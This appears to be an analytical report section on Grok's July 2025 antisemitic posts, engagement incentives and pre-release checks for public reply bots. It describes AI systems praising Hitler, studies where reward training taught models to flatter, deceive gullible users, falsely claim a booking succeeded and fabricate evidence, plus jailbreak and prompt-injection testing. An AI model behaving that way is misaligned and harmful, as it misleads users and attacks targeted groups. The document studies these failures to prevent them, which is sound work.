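### How far can the 0.09% be trusted?

Even a rate of 0.09% would mean about 280 toxic posts a day at the volume that Mei and colleagues measured in autumn 2025. The rate is also hard to reconcile with the events of 8 July, when the bot praised Hitler. The collection period includes that day, yet Detoxify labelled no reply an identity attack. Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a conservative lower bound because the worst posts may have disappeared before collection.

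Deletion probably explains part of the gap. The researchers found threads by searching for the bot's replies, so they could not find threads through the July posts that xAI had deleted. About 10% of the threads they did find were missing posts.

They also sampled fewer threads in July. In most months they took up to 300 threads from every six-hour block, but in July and the first week of August they took about 150 while they adjusted their software. The July failure lasted 16 hours, or roughly three blocks. With a little over two bot replies per thread, the sample would contain at most about 1,000 replies from that period.

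The study sampled so few replies that it could have missed a lot of hateful content. Members of Congress counted about 100 repetitions of a neo-Nazi trope in one hour. At autumn's volume, those would make up less than 1% of that hour's replies, and the study would have sampled about 55 replies from the hour. The sample could easily have included none of the 100, even if xAI had deleted nothing.

The scoring method may have hidden some identity attacks. Detoxify's general toxicity score had to exceed 0.9 before the software checked most of the specific labels, and it checked for identity attacks last. An obscene antisemitic reply would therefore count as obscene rather than as an identity attack. This probably matters little, because the annotators read all the flagged replies and found almost no severe abuse, but they could not review replies that the software never flagged.

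Many of the July posts were extreme in meaning but contained few abusive words. Czopek quotes one with no slurs or swearing in which Grok explained how Hitler would deal with people who had certain surnames, up to and including camps. A toxicity tool may score such a post lower than a rude joke.

The tool also flags posts that do little harm. The study's examples include a profane translation of a condolence message, written in a rapper's style at a user's request. So the 0.09% mainly measures crude language. It is decent evidence that Grok rarely swore at people or insulted them, but it doesn't measure how often Grok posted hateful ideas.

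A different threshold can also produce a very different rate. Yan and colleagues ran Detoxify on the Grok conversations in their collection and counted any message scoring 0.1 or higher as toxic. This flagged 3.7% of Grok's messages, about 40 times the share in @GrokSet. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.3%, the highest rate among the five chatbots. Claude had the highest rate under Detoxify, 6.4%, but from only 946 conversations. The samples also differed, since theirs contained longer answers from private chats that users had chosen to share.

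### Retrieving tainted posts

A bot can also pick up hateful material when nobody in the thread is hostile, because bots that search X use strangers' posts as evidence. In one @GrokSet thread, a user asked about illegal guns in Ontario, and Grok based part of its answer on what people on X were saying about police enforcement. If such posts are false or hateful, the search can bring them into a conversation whose participants have never seen them.

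In July 2025, Grok's own posts influenced its later answers. After the bot called itself "MechaHitler", users shared screenshots, news outlets reported the story, and the name became a meme. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on the night of 9 July. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, the model had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the internet, found the meme and used it in its answer.

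By 13 July, users were sharing screenshots in which Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, gave its surname as "Hitler" and wrote nothing else. Tech Issues Today collected some of these posts. The screenshots appear to show the chat assistant rather than the public reply bot, but once they were on X, a later search by either could find them. In this loop, a bot's post led to news coverage and jokes, which appeared in search results and led to a new answer that people posted again.

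Deleting the original posts could not break this loop, because the coverage stayed online. Replacing the model did not break it either. Czopek reports that Grok 3 wrote the posts of 8 July, and Grok 4 repeated the name, which it could do even if the name was not in its weights.

Grok 4 had a related problem with questions about its opinions. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison suspected that this was unintended and that the model searched whenever a question concerned its own identity.

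xAI changed the prompts on 15 July. For questions about the bot's identity, behaviour or preferences, a new instruction warned that outside sources "cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching the web or X. xAI later extended the instruction with the words "even when asked", which suggests that users could still make the model search by requesting it. For questions about opinions, another line told Grok to rely on its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

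These instructions address the two faults that xAI noticed. They do not stop the bot from retrieving a hateful post about a politician or a religious group, and they depend on the model detecting when a question is about itself. A user who sincerely wants to know what Grok posted the week before may also get a worse answer, because the instructions tell the model not to look it up.

### Is user provocation a defence?

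Microsoft and Musk both pointed to users. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on Tay, while Musk wrote that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". According to Czopek, the remark about the Texas floods that led to the "Steinberg" replies came from a troll account. Grok praised Hitler after a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem. People who deliberately provoke such replies deserve some of the blame, but the user's question did not mention Hitler, and Grok both chose him and explained why he would be effective.

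Provocation is neither rare nor new, which weakens the defence. Bobek and colleagues classed only 0.4% of prompts as harassment, but at autumn's volume that would be more than 1,200 a day. When Microsoft released Tay in 2016, it could plausibly claim to have overlooked one kind of attack. An operator that put a bot on the same platform nine years later knew what had happened to Tay and had to expect that people would try to make its bot say hateful things.

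xAI's own explanation also counts against blaming users. There were trolls on X before 7 July and after the fix, and Grok usually deflected them. What changed overnight was the bot's configuration. (The first hateful posts probably attracted more people who wanted to bait the bot, so the users' behaviour did not stay entirely the same.)

The harm can also fall on someone who did not provoke the bot, such as the woman whom Grok wrongly identified as "Cindy Steinberg". The operator had decided to publish Grok's replies without review.

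An operator can foresee that people will provoke its bot, but it cannot prevent every bad reply, because some user will always find an approach that no test included. One offensive post after days of effort by a determined person is little evidence that the operator was careless. It is better to judge the operator by what it could have found out beforehand. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, members of Congress asked xAI whether its evaluations before the updates of 14 May and 4 July had shown any warning signs. Either xAI released the updates despite a warning, or its tests probably left out the kind of hostile thread that appears on X every day.

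## How do engagement incentives weaken a chatbot's safeguards?

An operator that expects hostile users may still hesitate to tighten its safeguards, because a stricter bot may be less popular. Companies judge and steer their products by engagement metrics such as time spent, likes or replies. Pursuing this attention can weaken a bot's safeguards through the bot's instructions, company targets that lead managers to relax the content rules, and training that rewards whatever users approve of. Ranking systems can add to the harm by showing provocative replies to more people. Researchers have tested the effects of training in several experiments. The evidence on company targets comes mostly from journalists and former employees, and the evidence on ranking mostly concerns posts written by people.

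### Instructions to be engaging

xAI partly blamed the antisemitic posts of July 2025 on a single instruction to its public bot, "keep it engaging". It wrote much stronger instructions for its companions, which are characters that users talk to in private. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin quote several in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026. The newspaper obtained the prompts from the source code of Grok's website and verified them. The prompt for Ani, an anime-style companion, instructed it to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from users and to be extremely jealous. Another prompt called for "a magnetic, unforgettable connection", and a third recommended reviving a stalled conversation with a fun question or a random story.

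A refusal tends to end a conversation, so an instruction to keep people talking discourages refusals. The Post's evidence shows what xAI asked for, but the reporters did not test how the companions behaved without these instructions. An operator could test this with little effort by removing the instructions and comparing the companions' behavior, much as xAI did with the reply bot's prompt after the July failure.

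### Targets that loosen policy

Musk spent much more time at xAI after he left the US government in May 2025. According to the Post, he repeatedly promoted a metric called "user active seconds" in meetings, which measured how long people spent conversing with Grok. The newspaper reports that xAI came to accept sexual material as part of a push for popularity.

| Claim | Basis in the Post's report |
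|---|---|
| xAI asked staff who help train Grok to agree to work with sexual, violent and other offensive material | A copy of the waiver, which two former employees confirmed receiving |
| Companion prompts aimed to hold users' attention | Source code that the Post verified |
| Musk championed "user active seconds" | Two unnamed people |
| xAI had told staff to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn from it, and later dropped this rule | Three unnamed people for the rule, two for the change |
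| X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities | Two unnamed people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |

The Post's reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of whom feared retribution if named. Neither the companies nor Musk answered the Post's detailed questions. Several accounts of the same change are better evidence than one, but readers cannot judge whether these sources were well placed or held a grudge.

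A target for active seconds could lead to looser policy without anyone deciding to cause harm. An hour of sexual role-play adds as many active seconds as an hour of help with a tax return, so a rule against the role-play lowers the figure at once. A manager who watches only this figure sees that drop but not the harm the rule prevents.

Restricting adult content could have greatly reduced Grok's traffic. Two former xAI employees claimed that more than half of it involved pornographic or other adult material, according to a later report by The Information, a technology publication, relayed by the Korean outlet Herald Business. The same report put xAI's safety team at about six people in late 2025 and said it had since shrunk. The Post's figure may differ because the team grew towards the end of the year or because the sources counted different people. The Post described the team's job as preventing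 major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its figure leaves out X's own safety teams and the xAI leaders responsible for product safety and model behaviour. Three of those leaders announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Even six people would be far fewer than the dozens the Post reported on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals.

Meta is a useful comparison because its permissive rules were in writing. *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, published by Reuters on 14 August 2025, is based on an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out acceptable behaviour for Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the full text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed bots to have romantic or sensual conversations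 with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech, except for statements that demean people for characteristics such as race. They also let a bot write false claims about a living person if it added that the claims were untrue.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples involving children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently and had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta later made its chatbots block romantic conversations with teenagers.

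The document lists Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist as having approved it, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that these examples were a mistake. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, US Senator Markey calls the lapse "inexplicable". The evidence linking the examples to engagement is weaker. The approvals do not show a motive, and the reported passages do not mention engagement. However, a personal blog post, *Today's Articles (19/8/2025)* (kermit, 2025), quotes a press report in which two unnamed people said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If they were right, the pressure at Meta resembled what former employees describe at xAI.

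### How approval teaches flattery

Developers often finish training a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. The score, called the reward, usually combines several signals. With only two, it would be

$$R = w_q q + w_a a$$

where $q$ rates the quality of an answer, $a$ measures how much users approve of it, and the weights $w_q$ and $w_a$ add up to 1.

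Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality has 80% of the weight and approval has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.58. If the developer lowers the weight on quality to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. Training then makes flattery more likely, although nobody asked for it and users still prefer many good answers to bad ones.

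OpenAI believes that something like this happened to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The company rolled out an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users soon complained of uncritical praise, even for delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

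OpenAI published a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. It explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change.

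The update had passed several kinds of test:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.
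- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later described this as the wrong call. The A/B test was weak because it measured approval partly through thumbs ratings, which had also become part of the training reward. Flattery that won approval in training would probably win it in the test too, and look like an improvement.

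By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good.

It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but this may not solve the problem. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared training objectives by how much each raised a chatbot's predicted retention, or how likely users were to keep coming back. A mix of several objectives did best, but rewarding user agreement alone achieved 95% of the mix's improvement. These results are predictions, not counts of returning users. If they are accurate, training a chatbot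 on a long-term metric could also teach it to flatter users.

A public bot with the same fault might endorse a hateful claim. The person who tagged the bot would probably approve, and the people the claim attacks might have no say in the rating.

### Experiments with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the GPT-4o update, showed that training a model on user approval can make it behave harmfully. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. When these users liked hearing support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs, the model learned to encourage those plans. It also learned to agree with extreme political views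 and to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-like conversations gullible. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while still behaving well with nearly everyone else. Such a fault would barely change an average over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it, even in versions of the model trained only on gullible users. A bot on X may be able to read a user's earlier posts, which could contain similar cues.

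Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. The researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety training data, even as 75% of the mix, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved scores on the standard tests.

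In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a task closer to public posting. They gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, news articles to turn into social media posts. For each article, a model wrote two posts, and 20 simulated readers with different biographies chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the post most readers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' written comments. They then tested the models on 1,024 new articles, telling them to remain truthful.

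After training with text feedback, Qwen beat the version without that training in about 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. One of these posts raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from the reported 78 to 80, which made the story slightly more dramatic and less accurate without expressing an extreme opinion.

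The widely quoted 188.6% increase comes from this case, the worst of eight. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers described only by age, income and similar facts.

| Model and simulated readers | Change in disinformation, training on preferred posts | Change with text feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, readers with biographies | +139.2% | +188.6% |
| Llama, readers with biographies | −14.7% | −28.9% |
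| Qwen, readers with demographic profiles | −11.9% | +77.4% |
| Llama, readers with demographic profiles | −25.1% | −3.4% |

Disinformation fell in five of the eight cases, even though the trained models beat the untrained ones in all eight. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became more common with the first set of readers but slightly less common, on average, with the second. The experiment shows that training a model to win an audience can make it less truthful, but doesn't always do so.

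GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the readers, and GPT-4o judged whether the posts contained disinformation. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's judgment on 18 of 20 posts. El and Zou tested real people's preferences only for sales pitches, where participants chose the trained Llama's text 56.2% of the time. They acknowledge that real users might notice and punish fabrication. They also compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so the change may have come from further training on social media posts rather than from the audience's choices.

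*The Moltbook Files* (2026) gives a reason to take this second possibility seriously. Its researchers trained models on text from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and on a similar amount of text from Reddit. The Moltbook and Reddit models showed similar declines in truthfulness and in scores on a test of broader misbehaviour. These models learned to imitate existing posts, with no reward for engagement. A convincing test of the engagement reward would therefore compare a model trained with that reward to one trained on randomly chosen posts.

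Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) later tested a related reward in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* and found a much larger effect. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen model acted as prosecutor and had to base its case on a fixed list of evidence, while a larger one acted as juror and gave its probability of convicting. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for increasing that probability. With a sceptical juror, the smaller of the two prosecutor models tested raised it by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 afterwards. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

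Many of these inventions may not have been deliberate lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial. Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, also went with greater persuasion. The reward did not distinguish between these and fabrication, so training could favour whichever was easier to learn. (The same model played the juror and identified the fabrications, so errors in its judgment could have affected both measures.)

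Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining three measures: guidance on acceptable strategies, a small amount of training on honest examples, and a penalty for dishonest strategies in the reward. Training the prosecutor to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The study supports the general concern that a reward for influencing an audience can favour fabrication unless the developer also penalises it. It does not replicate El and Zou's result, because persuading one juror is different from attracting likes.

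### Does ranking reward provocation?

A ranking system acts after a bot has posted, so it doesn't weaken the bot's safeguards directly. It can make each failure worse. If a share $p$ of a bot's replies are abusive, and each gets $k$ times as many views as an ordinary reply, then the abusive share of all views is

$$V = \frac{kp}{1+(k-1)p}$$

If one reply in 10,000 is abusive and abusive replies get ten times the usual views, about one view in 1,000 would be of an abusive reply. Ranking would affect the bot itself only if the operator used likes or views to train the model or choose between prompts. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI does this.

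There is good evidence that engagement ranking can favour hostile posts written by people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select only striking results. Twitter's ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility but might also have shown people more of what they already believed.

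In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction.

Both studies predate @grok's arrival in X's threads. Their results may not apply to it, because a bot has no obvious side to support and X's default settings put its replies at a disadvantage. In Bobek and colleagues' sample from spring 2025, the median Grok reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Migliarini and colleagues found an engagement gap between Grok and people at every stage of a conversation.

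These figures cover all of Grok's replies, most of which were mild, so they don't show how abusive ones perform. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It examined Chirper, a social network whose members are AI agents, and found that agents that posted toxic content received somewhat more engagement overall than those that did not. Yet for 80% of these toxic agents, non-toxic posts did slightly better than toxic ones, while for the other 20%, toxic posts attracted far more engagement. If bots on human networks follow the same pattern, provocation will usually fail to attract attention but occasionally attract a lot of it. An operator that looks only at the average could miss this.

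### Do weaker safeguards pay?

Grok's growth in January 2026 is often cited as evidence that engagement incentives weaken a chatbot's safeguards, though other factors may partly explain it. During the controversy over Grok's sexualised edits of people's photographs, average daily downloads of the app between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to market data in the Post's report. Grok also entered the top ten free apps on Apple's store. But Musk was promoting a new model at the time, and the controversy itself gave Grok a lot of publicity. People who download an app out of curiosity may not keep using it.

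Growth after a failure does not show that the company wanted the failure. According to Knobloch's *Media report*, X called the images "isolated cases" and blamed a failure of its safeguards. In The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Musk gives another reason for the companions, predicting that they will strengthen people's real-world relationships and raise the birth rate. The companion prompts are much better evidence of intent, because xAI wrote them to hold attention. They support the claim that the company pursued engagement through sexual and emotional content, but not that it wanted illegal images or antisemitic posts.

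A company can also lose users and money because of safety failures. Several countries blocked Grok or opened investigations into it, and advertisers may not want their brands to appear beside abuse. Even flattery drives some people away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who stopped chatting with a chatbot and used it only for practical tasks after noticing that it flattered them. Many suspected that the company had chosen flattery to keep them engaged.

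These losses give companies a commercial reason to maintain safeguards, but a weaker one when the harm falls on other people. Someone whose photograph a bot has altered may never have used the bot, so their distress doesn't lower any engagement metric. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears such harms, and that companies may have to answer for them only if found legally liable.

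## Which checks should a change pass before it goes live?

Even under commercial pressure, an operator can decide in advance how a change reaches the public. Software companies have long run new code through a fixed series of checks, and a similar series would suit a bot's instructions and filters. The series for a public reply bot could have six steps.

| Step | What happens | What it catches | What it can miss |
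|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | An employee writes down the change, the reason and the expected effect | Edits with no record or clear purpose | Effects that the author did not foresee |
| Approval | A second person approves the complete configuration | Edits by one person acting alone | Harmful changes that both people want |
| Regression tests | The old and new configurations answer the same fixed set of cases | Known faults that return or get worse | Faults that no case covers |
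| Adversarial tests | Testers try to provoke the bot in new ways | New weaknesses | Failures that depend on crowds or live events |
| Canary release | The new configuration writes a small share of public replies | Failures that only real traffic produces | Rare failures |
| Full release | The new configuration takes over while the old one stays ready | Failures too rare for the canary, if somebody keeps watching | Anything that the monitoring overlooks |

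### One version for the whole configuration

A bot's posts depend on the combination of its prompts, model version, retrieval sources, filters and routing rules. An operator that tests a new prompt with one model and releases it with another has not tested the bot that the public will use. It can avoid this by giving the whole configuration a single version number. If an engineer then changes any part of version 212, the result is version 213, which has to go through the checks again.

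Separate releases also make failures hard to trace. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, gives an example. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, was getting worse. Anthropic found three causes: a setting that made the model reason less, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt. Each had gone live on a different date and affected different traffic, so together they looked like a general decline. If every reply carries the number of a complete version, staff can sort complaints by version and see when each problem began.

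The version should include the prompt exactly as the model receives it. Some bots assemble their instructions from several places, and according to xAI, this is how old lines got back into @grok's prompt in July 2025. The release software can assemble the complete text beforehand, show it to the reviewer and calculate a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any character changes. The live system then recalculates the fingerprint of the operator's text and posts nothing if it differs from the approved one. This check would probably have stopped the July update, because the prompt changed even though nobody had edited it.

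### Approval that one person cannot skip

xAI already had a review process in May 2025, and somebody got round it. A written rule stops only the people who follow it, so the operator has to enforce approval through access rights. Employees who write prompts can propose a change but cannot publish it. Only the release software can alter the live bot, and it rejects any version that lacks approval from someone other than the author. The few administrators who could switch this off should need a second person too.

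xAI has not published such a rule. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, includes system prompts among the safeguards that enforce the company's refusal policy, but has no rule on who must approve a change to them. xAI does promise to give employees only the access they need, in a passage about protecting its services and users' data. It also bases its security on NIST 800-171, a set of requirements from the US standards agency that covers the approval of system changes and limits on who may make them. It is unclear whether xAI applies these to prompts. The company refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as well, a voluntary guide that it consults in annual reviews.

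xAI plans a full risk assessment at least once a year and may test a model again at certain points in between. These include the release of an updated model, a serious incident, and a new use or integration that materially increases risk. A prompt edit is not on the list, so somebody would first have to suspect that it was dangerous.

The assessment might not cover hateful posts anyway. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) and *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) dealt with malicious use and loss of control. The 2026 version lists four domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale harmful manipulation. xAI allows for other risks but does not list abuse by its own public bot.

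A reviewer can have the access rights to block a change and still not be independent of the owner. The instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims matched Musk's public wishes, so an employee would have needed some courage to reject it. An operator can let a safety team with its own reporting line block a release, though the owner may still overrule the team. Showing the owner test results makes it harder to release a more hateful bot by accident, and leaves a record if the owner releases it anyway.

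### What the tests should contain

A regression test can only find the faults that its cases cover. Anthropic wrote a new line for Claude Code's prompt, instructing the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no decline, so the company released the change on 16 April. It later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o had a similar gap in 2025, because none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery.

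Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model, and to keep measuring the effect of each line. It has also built tools that make prompt edits easier to review and audit. These rules are unusually specific, but Anthropic wrote them to protect the quality of a programming tool, and a public reply bot needs different test cases.

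A pre-release test needs whole hostile threads, because one rude question does not show whether the bot will imitate ten rude posts. @GrokSet, the collection by Migliarini and colleagues, could supply realistic ones. A tester would cut each thread just before one of Grok's replies and let the new configuration write the next post. The threads would need some editing first, because the researchers replaced users' names with neutral tokens and removed links. Testers should add invented names from many backgrounds, since a surname prompted some of Grok's worst replies in July 2025. They should then run the same thread with different names to see whether the answer changes.

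The threads should also cover the main languages in which people address the bot. For its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI tested refusals in six languages by translating harmful English requests into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, and the model complied with 0.93% of the full set. But native speakers have to write some of the cases, because the coded phrases that racists use in Arabic or Japanese are often not translations of English ones.

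Unrelated questions belong in the test set because they reveal a topic that somebody has forced into the prompt. If a bot brings up South Africa in one of every ten replies about baseball or dogs, 30 such questions have a 96% chance of exposing the problem. The May 2025 edit seems to have affected replies at least that often, so a few minutes of testing would probably have caught it.

Testers also have to use the live interface with search switched on. Willison reported that Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" meme through search, which a test without search would have missed. Passing a test in the app also doesn't show that a change would pass on @grok, where Common Sense Media found weaker rules. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of the version it uses to try out new features.

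Live search results change from day to day, so if a reply gets worse, the cause may be the new configuration or a new search result. The operator can run each case with saved results to make the comparison fair, and again with live results, which may uncover new problems.

xAI's published tests cover some of this. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports refusals separately for the website and the interface for programmers, and the company tested the model in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) with its production system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) again concentrates on malicious use and loss of control. For Grok 4.6, xAI published no separate result for hate speech. Its general set of harmful requests may include some, but a low average can hide a high rate in one category. The model was also not yet available on X when the card came out, so the results do not cover the prompt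 and search tools of the public bot.

Adversarial tests are meant to find failures that the fixed regression set doesn't cover. People or other models try to make the new configuration fail, adapting their approach to its answers. xAI tested Grok 4 with AgentDojo, which measures whether malicious tools and users can divert a model from its assigned task to a harmful one, such as sending out private data. Someone testing a reply bot could similarly plant a racist page among its search results. Testers should add every attack that works to the regression set.

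Operators should repeat both kinds of test with every new model, because an upgrade can reduce one weakness and worsen another. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of xAI's standard jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. But its compliance rate on StrongREJECT, a published test of harmful requests, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. It also complied with 1.0% of longer attacks, many of them spread over several turns. xAI gives no earlier figure for these attacks.

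### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose that a bot passes all $n$ of its tests. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appear in a trial. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that zero events do not prove a drug is harmless. The table applies the rule to a bot with the volume that Mei and colleagues measured for @grok in autumn 2025.

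| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Bad posts a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | about 330 | about 2,800 |
| 0.09% | about 3,300 | about 280 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 31 |

These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has settled what rate is acceptable. The middle row uses the share of Grok's replies that Migliarini and colleagues' software flagged as toxic. A run of 30,000 tests should be practical, since @grok wrote that many replies in about two hours and 20 minutes. Staff would only have to read the replies that a classifier flagged and a sample of the rest.

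Operators need to count clean tests separately for each language. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that researchers can apply the rule to subgroups such as age groups. An operator that spreads 3,300 clean tests evenly over ten languages has 330 for each, and can rule out only failure rates above about 0.9% in any one language.

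The rule also assumes that the test detects every failure. If a classifier detects only a share $s$ of the hateful replies, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$. With a classifier that detects half of them, ruling out a rate of 0.09% takes about 6,700 tests with no detected failures. A toxicity tool could detect a far smaller share of hateful posts that contain no abusive words.

To estimate what the public will see, the operator has to test the bot on threads drawn at random from recent traffic. Deliberately hostile threads are useful instead for comparing versions. If the old configuration fails on 10 of 1,000 hostile threads and the new one fails on 40, the change has probably made the bot worse, even though most real threads are milder. Running one thread ten times does not count as ten independent tests, because the replies have nearly the same context.

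### Trying the change on a small share of traffic

In a canary release, the new configuration handles a small part of live traffic while the old one handles the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* requires a way to give the change to only some users, a way to judge whether it is good or bad, and a release process that uses that judgment. The method comes from ordinary web services. Théo Chamley of Google Cloud reports that the navigation app Waze expects canary releases to prevent a quarter of its incidents, though this is Waze's own estimate and appears in a post promoting release software.

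If 0.09% of a reply bot's posts are toxic under the old configuration, 10,000 replies will contain 9 toxic ones on average. If the new configuration raises the rate tenfold, they will contain 90. An operator that stops the release at 20 toxic replies would almost certainly catch the tenfold increase, and would stop a release that left the rate unchanged only about once in a thousand times. It would catch a doubling of the rate only about a third of the time. These figures are illustrative and assume that replies fail independently.

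Bad replies cluster in live traffic. A thread that provokes one is likely to provoke another, a news event can produce many hostile threads in an afternoon, and trolls gather once they notice that the bot is misbehaving. Statisticians allow for such clusters by dividing the number of replies by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies within it. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.5, a canary of 10,000 replies gives the operator only as much information as about 1,800 independent replies.

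The operator can reduce the problem by comparing the canary's replies with those the old configuration writes during the same hours. It should assign each thread to only one version, because two versions in the same thread would read and perhaps imitate each other's posts. Some contact will remain, since either version can find the other's posts through search.

A larger canary represents users better but exposes more of them to a bad release, and a slower one gives better data but delays the release, according to the software company New Relic's summary of a talk by Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič. At @grok's autumn volume, a canary with 1% of traffic would take about 76 hours to produce 10,000 replies, and one with 5% would take about 15 hours.

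*Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to Spinnaker, the release software that Netflix and Google developed, recommends putting critical measures in their own group. For a reply bot, that group should include a measure of hateful posts. If the operator combined all the measures into one score, quick answers and many likes could offset hateful posts.

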